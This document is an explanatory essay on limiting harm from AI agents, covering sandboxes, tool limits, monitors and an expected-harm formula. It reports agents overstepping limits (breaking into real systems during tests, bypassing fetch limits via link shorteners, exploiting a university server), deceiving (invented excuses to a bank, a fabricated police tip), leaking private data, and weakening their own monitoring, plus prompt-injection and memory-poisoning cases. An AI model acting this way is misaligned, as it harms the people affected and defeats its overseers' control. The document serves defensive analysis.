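An agent can also misuse a permitted tool when nobody is trying to trick it. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports a simulation by the testing company Vals AI, in which six assistants tried to get a refund for a cancelled train journey. The deadline for claims had passed a week earlier. The simulated user told them to try everything possible and offered no help.

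Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of the local member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 found a confidential email about the illness of the passenger's mother, told five organisations about the illness, and wrongly gave it as the reason for the late claim. When the bank asked for identity checks that only the passenger could complete, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses, including that she was abroad. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve weeks. Vals AI ran each model only once, so the comparison between models is weak, but the runs show that such behaviour occurs.

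These harms need different remedies. A cap on messages per recipient would have stopped most of Grok's emails. A label on the confidential email, listing who may read it, could have kept the train company from learning about the illness. No comparable rule would catch Gemini's excuses, because each was an ordinary email to the passenger's own bank. A more honest model would not have written them, and a person who read the drafts and knew where the passenger was could have stopped them.

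Checking afterwards is less useful for emails, because the sender can't take them back. Payments are easier to reverse, but customers can't count on a reversal. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, November 2026) reported that Chase had warned that authorised transactions might not be reversible, and that Citi had told customers they could be liable for errors made by AI assistants. American consumer law may still protect customers against some unauthorised transfers, but it is less clear whether it covers a mistaken payment by an agent that the customer chose to connect.

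### Text that a person acts on

Sometimes the agent causes harm without calling any consequential tool, because a person believes what it writes. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxes explicitly leaves out inaccurate and manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. Narisetty and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's CaMeL is also not designed to prevent this kind of harm.

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes what happened when Alex Rivlin searched Google for the phone number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean to book a shuttle. The AI Overview, a response that Google's model writes for some searches, highlighted a scammer's number. Rivlin called it, and the person who answered knew the prices and pick-up points in Venice. Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. Two bogus charges appeared the next day. He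 cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

Scammers typically set this up by posting a false number on review sites and message boards until search engines treat it as credible. The posts need to contain only a false fact, not instructions to the model, so training a model to ignore injected commands would not remove the problem. Limits on tools would not have helped either, because the model only displayed a number, and Rivlin made the call and the payment.

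Wrong text can do harm without any attacker. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. A year later, a support bot at the coding company Cursor gave a developer a made-up rule that each subscription covered only one device.

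The damage such text does depends on how readily people believe it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the wrong answer. When nobody revealed the correct answers, these assistants persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for assistants that were always right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistants' success rate fell to 21%.

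The researchers had instructed the assistants to be as persuasive as possible, so these rates are more informative about a manipulated model than about one that makes occasional mistakes. Feedback also worked less well on questions people were unsure about. In one experiment, 61% of participants accepted an assistant's fifth answer just after seeing it give four wrong ones in a row. Participants realised the assistant was often wrong, but in a survey afterwards they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

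Warning users that an answer draws on untrusted text, which FIDES's labels make possible, may not help much either, because an answer can influence readers who are already sceptical of it. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, participants said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

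A seller can exploit this without learning anything about the buyer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, gave an assistant running on GPT-5 three products or services to compare for a simulated user. The seller controlled only the text attached to its own product. In the attack, that text contained general instructions:

- keep this product at the centre of the comparison
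- connect it to whatever the assistant knows about the user's needs
- offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist

The assistant supplied the personal details from information it already had permission to read. The attack added no permissions and changed no facts about the products. Simulated users chose the seller's product more often than they did with neutral text, by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. Six language models played the users, so the effect on people is unknown. But the experiment exposes a weakness in human approval, because the user made the final decision in every case based on the assistant's own account of the options.

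Website owners already plant instructions for models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a large survey of web pages, found instructions aimed at search systems, customer-support agents and hiring software, including attempts to manipulate reputations. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Models rarely complied, though smaller ones did up to 8% of the time.

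A tighter limit can prevent wrong text when a trustworthy source exists. Two search specialists told The Washington Post that Google has vetted databases of business information and should take phone numbers only from them. No database holds the right answer for a summary or a recommendation, so the main protection in those cases is a better model. Later checks work when the truth emerges quickly and cheaply, but Moffatt learned it only after paying for the ticket, when the airline refused the claim.

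### Outputs that take effect later

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs inside, but it does not restrict what other programs and people do afterwards with the files it leaves behind. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent with write access to a project folder can still change the code in it. A coding agent needs that access to do its job. Suppose an injected instruction leads it to add a harmful line to a project's build script, the file that tells a computer how to assemble the finished program:

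1. The sandbox allows the edit, because the script is inside the project folder.
2. A developer accepts the change into the company's shared code.
3. A build server runs the script outside the sandbox, with the company's credentials.
4. Customers install the program that the server produced.

An agent can cause harm by editing files inside its project folder that other machines later run. The sandbox enforces its rules correctly throughout, and the harm occurs on the build server or a customer's computer. Several attacks in the INFUSE benchmark relied on edits of this kind. "The agent changes no file outside the project folder" is therefore a true effect bound, but it covers much less than it seems to.

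To find the real bound, a developer has to follow the tool path to its last reader, the last program or person that acts on what the agent wrote. The last reader can change without any change to the agent. The shop's agent ends each case with a sentence for the log, which at first only the staff read. Suppose the shop later adds a program that reads the log every night and ships a new lamp for each entry that mentions an agreed replacement. The agent's log sentence can now cause a shipment, and the cap on refunds doesn't apply to it. Similarly, the code for debugging output in Hardy's compiler was correct when it was written, but became dangerous when somebody gave the compiler the right to write to its own directory.

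The delay gives people time to check the code. GitHub has several safeguards before code from its Copilot coding agent reaches a running program. The agent can push changes to only one branch. By default, GitHub scans the agent's code for security flaws and compares new dependencies with a database of known malware. A person must review and merge the work, and the person who requested it can't approve it. Automated workflows, which may have access to a company's secrets, don't run until someone with write access starts them.

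However, waiting for workflows to be approved slowed down testing, so in March 2026 GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators turn off the approval requirement. A company that uses this setting removes a check between the agent's code and the company's secrets.

An approval also has to apply to the version that runs. In *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, a person approves a build script and the system records a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of that script and the other scripts it calls. If anyone edits one of these files afterwards, the hash no longer matches, and the system won't run the build until a person approves it again. *L3M* also requires the build to run in a sandbox, because some build tools run code while they assemble a program.

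Plain text can also take effect later, through an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts that attempt this, from 31 legitimate businesses. Many were in links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Microsoft reports that how well these prompts worked varied between assistants and over time. If one works, it may affect an answer weeks later about which supplier to choose, and the user may have no reason to connect that answer to the click.

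An assistant that asks before it saves anything would stop most of these attempts if users read the question. Users can also review stored memories and delete any they did not intend, as Microsoft recommends.

### Tasks that need a stranger's words

Many limits work by keeping untrusted content from influencing the decision to act. This is impossible when the user wants the agent to act on that content, such as by adding a meeting from a stranger's email to the calendar. The email has to determine whether the agent creates an event and when that event takes place.

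Fixed answer formats like those in FIDES limit what an attacker can influence. OpenAI similarly advises developers to extract only specific fields from outside text, which it says greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A meeting's date can have a fixed format, but its title and description are free text. An attacker could fill an afternoon the user was keeping for a client, or put a link to a fake login page in the description. Another assistant might later read the calendar and treat the description as the user's own words.

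The usual answer is to ask the user before adding the event. Narisetty and colleagues object that this lets the attacker try to fool the user and adds to approval fatigue. They think the deepest open problem in this area is that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

For some tasks, a developer can limit a tool to what a stranger is allowed to do. Anyone may propose a meeting, but only the user can accept it, so a calendar tool could create only tentative events, with a standard title, no description and no other guests. A malicious email could then do little more than clutter the calendar with events that the user can delete.

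Paying a bill is harder, because the account number has to come from the bill and a false one sends the money to a thief. A tighter rule blocks new suppliers as well as thieves, as the check in the simulated bank did. A better model may spot a clumsy forgery but not a careful one. The user, or the agent's software, needs to check the account number against a second source, such as an earlier contract or a call to the supplier's accounts office.

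### Limits that are wrong

A firm can also be mistaken about what its limits allow. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in an isolated environment had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If a leading AI company can misjudge such an environment, a small business should test whether its own list of what an agent can reach is accurate.

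Labels are one source of error. The prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as the user's message and so gets a trusted label, although an outside company wrote it. A label can also be too coarse. Microsoft points out that an assistant that trusts a whole website may also trust the comments strangers leave there. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specifies in enough detail how to assign the first labels. FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

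Access rules become harder to get right as they accumulate exceptions. The last time Hardy wrote down Tymshare's conditions for letting a program open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Adding a permission created security holes in programs that had been safe, while adding a restriction broke legitimate programs. A developer who lets an agent run any Python script to finish one job faces the same problem, because the permission remains for every later job.

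An approved service may also allow more than its approver knew, as PocketOS's access token did. The shop might connect its agent to a courier's website to look up deliveries, without noticing that the same account can redirect parcels. A customer could then use a forged notice to get the agent to send somebody else's lamp to a new address, and no refund rule would apply.

Once somebody finds that a limit is too loose, the direct remedy is to tighten it. The shop can ask the courier for an account that can only read delivery records. A better model makes fewer harmful calls in the meantime, although a capable model may discover the gap while trying to finish its task. To find such errors before they cause harm, the shop can have a test program attempt calls that the rules should block. It can also compare the kinds of calls that ran last month with those it meant to allow.

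### What partial cover is worth

People who favour tool limits accept that much of this harm remains, but argue that partial protection still makes the worst case less severe. For credentials, NVIDIA says an attacker who takes control of an agent should be able to use only the secrets provided for the current task. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC's David C argues for reducing both the risk and the impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a complete fix.

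This reply is convincing for harm that comes through tools. The customer who lies about the lamp gets $40, but cannot get $10,000 or another customer's address, however well the email is written. The limits help even if the other problems remain unsolved, since a cap on refunds works equally well whether or not the agent gives good advice about bulbs. Attackers may turn to whatever the agent is still allowed to do, but the shop can restrict that to actions that do little damage.

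The reply is weaker for harm that comes through text, because how bad the result can be depends on what the reader has the power to do. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who follows an assistant's poisoned recommendation and commits millions to a supplier. That assistant might have no tools at all. A company can limit the damage by restricting what one person can do alone, for instance by requiring a second signature on large contracts. Rivlin had no such safeguard when he read out his card number, and neither does someone who takes an assistant's medical advice at home. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job when the remaining risk is too high.

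## What training and monitoring add

Tool limits supply only part of the estimate a firm needs to judge whether the remaining risk is too high. The rest depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful, which training can reduce, and on whether anyone notices in time. Monitoring means examining what an agent reads, writes and does for signs of trouble. Some monitors examine each tool call before it runs and can block it, while others search the records afterwards. A monitor that blocks calls resembles a policy check, but it judges what looks dangerous instead of applying fixed rules, so it can make mistakes and cannot provide an effect bound.

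### Expected harm with three layers

For a single manipulated email to the online shop, the expected harm is

p × m × h

where p is the chance that the email leads the agent to attempt something harmful, m is the chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and h is the average harm that the limits then permit. The formula assumes that an attempt costs nothing if the monitor catches it.

Suppose p is 0.5%, as in the earlier refund example, and the shop's monitor misses 20% of harmful calls. With no cap on refunds, an attacker who gets through takes $2,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.005 × 0.2 × $2,000, or $2 per manipulated email. The table shows the effect of improving one layer at a time, again with invented numbers.

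| Change | p | m | h | Expected loss per manipulated email | Largest possible refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 20% | $2,000 | $2.00 | Whatever the payment service allows |
| Model obeys a tenth as often | 0.05% | 20% | $2,000 | $0.20 | Whatever the payment service allows |
| Monitor misses a tenth as many calls | 0.5% | 2% | $2,000 | $0.20 | Whatever the payment service allows |
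| $50 cap on refunds | 0.5% | 20% | $50 | $0.05 | $50 |
| All of these | 0.05% | 2% | $50 | $0.0005 | $50 |

A tenfold improvement in any layer reduces the average loss equally, so the shop can start with the cheapest improvement. Only the cap changes the last column. If attackers sent 10,000 manipulated emails in a year, the shop would expect to lose $20,000 with the original arrangement and $5 with all the improvements.

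The formula also shows where limits and monitoring do little to help. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly paid out $40 in 2% of its ordinary refund decisions. A mistaken refund looks like a correct one, so m is close to 100%, and $40 is under the cap. The expected loss is about 80 cents per decision, and the shop can reduce it mainly by lowering p.

### When one cause defeats two layers

A firm usually measures its layers separately and then multiplies the results, which can make the estimate far too low. Written exactly, the expected harm is

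P(attempt) × P(missed | attempt) × E(harm | attempt and missed)

where the vertical bar means "given" and E means the average. The middle term is the monitor's miss rate on attempts that have already fooled the agent. Its miss rate on attacks in general may be much lower.

Suppose the monitor is a second language model that reads the customer's email alongside the proposed refund. A forged notice from the returns team that fools the agent will often fool the monitor too. Suppose 50 of 10,000 manipulated emails fool the agent. A monitor whose failures were independent of the agent's would miss 10 of those 50. If it misses 45, the expected loss is $9 per email instead of $2. A better test score for the monitor doesn't solve this. If the monitor misses 1% of attacks in general but 90% of those that fool the agent, a loss estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 90.

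A shop that doesn't know how the two failures are related can be sure only that

P(attempt and missed) ≤ the smaller of P(attempt) and P(missed)

With the original numbers that is 0.5%, whereas multiplying gave 0.1%. The shop would have the same guarantee without a monitor. This problem affects the cap less, because the code compares an amount with a fixed number and never reads the email. Even if every email that fools the agent also gets past the monitor, the expected loss is at most 0.5% of $50, or 25 cents.

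Limits and the other layers can also fail from the same cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models.

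All of these arrangements relied on the same false assumption that nothing in the test could reach a real system. The network limit did not exist, the models had been given a reason to treat their targets as fictional, and the usual safeguards were not there to stop the attacks.

A monitor can give an attacker a way in. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one victim was a security firm whose malware scanner automatically installs Python packages, which let Claude's code steal credentials and reach more of the company's infrastructure.

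The shop can make it less likely that the agent and the monitor will fail together by giving them different information. If the monitor sees the proposed refund and the customer's order history but not the email, a forged notice in the email can't affect its decision, but the monitor can't detect the forgery either. Using two monitors, one that reads the email and one that doesn't, would cost more, but an attacker would have trouble defeating both with the same text.

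### Choosing among permitted actions

When a customer reports a broken lamp, the limits may allow the agent to give a refund, ask for a photograph or pass the case to staff. The model chooses among these actions, and training can improve its choices.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, includes a case where the rules left the choice to the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to recall someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

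In one incident, Claude used a form to send the police an invented witness statement. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the incident, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing many useful jobs on the web. A model with better judgement would not have sent the statement, even if the rules allowed it.

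Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the report as persistence, meaning that when a restriction kept Claude from completing a task, it looked for a way around the restriction and carried on. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples:

- Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that returned any file it asked for, including the script's own code. In that code it found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and it used the flaw to finish its calculations.
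- An unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form.
- Several models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used link-shortening services to get around length limits on some of Anthropic's tools for fetching web pages. Anthropic had set those limits to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks.

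The link-shortening case shows why how well a limit works depends partly on training. Most limits have gaps that their designers did not foresee, and an agent that treats each refusal as an obstacle will look for those gaps even when nobody is attacking. Persistence can raise h as well as p, because the agent may find a route that the limits were supposed to close. If the agent stops and reports the refusal, somebody has a chance to fix the gap before anything gets through it.

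Many tool calls fail for trivial reasons, such as a misspelt file name, and an agent that gave up each time would be useless. But it should stop when a call fails because somebody has decided not to allow it. Error messages can help the agent tell the difference. Progent's messages help a model that looks for a permitted alternative, but a persistent model could respond to them by looking for a way around the rule.

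Claude does sometimes stop. In one of the July incidents, a research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. During part of the test, it recognised that the cloud account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, and it ended the attack. Mint reports that Anthropic considered this encouraging but said more testing was needed to be sure. The model had already broken in by then, so stopping reduced the harm but didn't prevent it. Across the four incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

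OpenAI sets out the judgement it wants from its models in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that, but OpenAI's firm boundaries and human oversight still apply. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

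The instructions did not explicitly prohibit the tip on the police form, but an invented witness statement is dishonest and could mislead an investigation. The emphasis on oversight also counts against evading a limit, since the person who set it was exercising oversight. However, the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and only tests can show how often they do.

### Detecting misuse that every rule allows

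A monitor can look for patterns across many tool calls that each follow the rules. Every refund for an intact lamp passes the shop's checks, but 30 such refunds in a week, all to accounts opened that month, look like fraud. Once the staff see the pattern, they can add a rule, such as requiring a photograph before refunding a new customer.

Monitors that act before a tool call runs can also stop some attacks, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 give a rough estimate of how many they miss. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded against the model alone, and about 14 succeeded when probes checked for injected text, so the probes missed roughly a third of the attacks that would have worked. In the test of operating a screen, they missed about half, and the number of vulnerable scenarios stayed at one. The overall success rate can therefore be low even if the model and the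 probes both tend to fail in a particular situation.

In the browser test, no attacks succeeded with auto mode on, but only 11 scenarios had been vulnerable without it. If each of the 11 counts as one independent trial, the safeguards could still miss up to 24% of such cases, at 95% confidence. The evidence for auto mode is good, but much weaker than 1,290 tries would suggest.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a two-layer defence on a real server. They gave OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use tools, test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They then tried 169 attacks, with goals such as transferring money from the wallet or switching off the firewall. When the agent used GPT-5.3-Codex with no added defence, 27.2% of the attacks succeeded.

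The defence works in two steps:

1. Before the model reads anything, ordinary code searches the text for patterns typical of injections, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. It flags suspicious text but does not decide which tools may run.
2. When the agent requests a tool call, fixed rules take account of the tool, its arguments, the flags and the state of the session, including whether it has become tainted. The rules then allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. The researchers added seven rules for this particular set-up, for example to protect the wallet's credentials.

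With both layers in place, no attacks succeeded. The defence rarely interfered with ordinary work, holding 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocking 1 across 123 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the zero result has limits. They designed the rules for these attacks and tested the defence with only one model. They also count a call held for review as intercepted, which assumes the reviewer will refuse it, and tired reviewers often don't. Interruptions were few partly because the added rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. But neither layer is a language model, so a story that persuades the agent won't work on them. An attacker would have to find wording that avoids the patterns, or a permitted route to the same result.

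LivePI also reveals a less obvious reason why a model and its monitor could fail together. Before the researchers added the defence, all 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded against each of the five models they tested, because OpenClaw passed group messages to the model as if the user had written them. Any monitor that relied on OpenClaw to identify the sender would treat a stranger's request as the user's own.

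Searches of past records can find what live monitors miss, though often much later. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth break-in, from January 2026, only after discovering them in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models whose work it reviews, although the first scan did look for concrete signs.

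Anthropic used this evidence to add new controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes. Models had used these errors but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

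Monitoring still leaves gaps. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its planned stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. OpenAI disclosed in the same month that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

### What limits give back

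Monitoring depends on at least one tool limit, because an agent that can edit its own monitor can defeat it. Anderson's requirement that a check be tamperproof applies to the monitor, so the agent's credentials should not let it change the monitor's settings or delete the logs.

Limits also reduce the number of calls a monitor has to check. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, of which 50 are refunds and the rest are lookups and emails. If the agent can look up any order and email anyone, the monitor has to check all 1,000 calls for leaked addresses and bad refunds. At a 2% false alarm rate, the staff get about 20 false alarms a day. If the agent can see only the sender's orders and reply only to the sender, it can't leak another customer's address, so the monitor can check only the 50 refunds. The staff then get about one false alarm a day and are more likely to investigate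 each alarm properly.

A limit on the rate of harm also gives people time to respond, because

loss before anyone responds ≤ daily cap × number of days

The Philadelphia police received the false tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. The department called the delay unacceptable, although it had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to its Real-Time Crime Center. If the shop's staff took as long to notice a fraud, the $1,000 daily cap would limit the loss to about $72,000. That is a lot for a small shop, but without the cap the loss would have no known limit. Holding each refund for a day also helps, because an alarm that arrives two hours after the agent's call can still stop the payment.

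Extra time is useful only if someone receives an alert. Each session in which Claude broke into real systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who knew about it could have intervened.

### Three positions on relying on the model

Some writers argue that a model should never be the control. The August 2026 O'Reilly essay comes close to this position, requiring that ordinary code check any consequential action. Willison also prefers protections that do not rely on a model's judgement. The argument is convincing for any harm that a rule can describe, such as a transfer to an unapproved account. LivePI supports it because a few simple rules helped to stop attacks that had fooled a capable model.

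Taken literally, though, the position is impossible to follow, because the model has to choose whenever the rules allow more than one action. It decided whether to send the police tip, and it decides whether a customer's story about a broken lamp is plausible. The O'Reilly essay itself leaves judgements about phishing to the model, as long as the consequences can be reversed. When the network limit in Anthropic's tests failed without anyone noticing, better judgement by the model was one of the few things left that could have prevented the break-ins. A more defensible version is that a model should never be the only control on an effect the firm can't accept.

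Anthropic holds that layered safeguards are enough to keep the risk from its current models low. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model's behaviour or aims conflict with what its developers intended. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also claims that safeguards such as monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. For pervasive unknown misalignment, it rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely".

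Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but METR says that it made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.

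If METR is right, much of the current safety comes from what the models cannot yet do, such as carrying out a complex harmful plan without being noticed. That protection will weaken as models improve, even if every safeguard keeps working as well as it does now. However, METR is concerned with catastrophes. The shop can reasonably rely on its layers, because its limits keep each loss small and it can measure how often losses happen.

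A more optimistic view is that better models will make most limits unnecessary. OpenAI partly agrees: it expects the most intelligent models to resist manipulation well, but does not think firms can always rely on them. Anthropic has acted on a related idea by making auto mode the default in Claude Code, where a model now reviews tool calls that a person used to approve. Sandboxing is still available alongside auto mode.

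The formula partly supports this position. A limit is worth keeping while the harm it prevents exceeds the value of the legitimate work it blocks. In the shop's example, the $50 cap reduces the expected loss by $1.95 per manipulated email. If the model became a thousand times harder to fool, the cap would save only about a fifth of a cent per email. Strict policies based on labels block many legitimate tasks, so they would then be hard to justify for low-stakes work.

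But a cap on refunds is easy to keep, and some improvements in models increase the need for limits. Claude Mythos Preview got into the university's server because it could find a flaw in the code, while a weaker model might have stopped at the error message. Limits become unnecessary only if models attempt less harm, and greater ability alone doesn't ensure that. Testing also can't realistically show that a model is safe enough when the possible effects are rare and severe, such as the loss of a live database, but it is easy to keep a backup out of the agent's reach.
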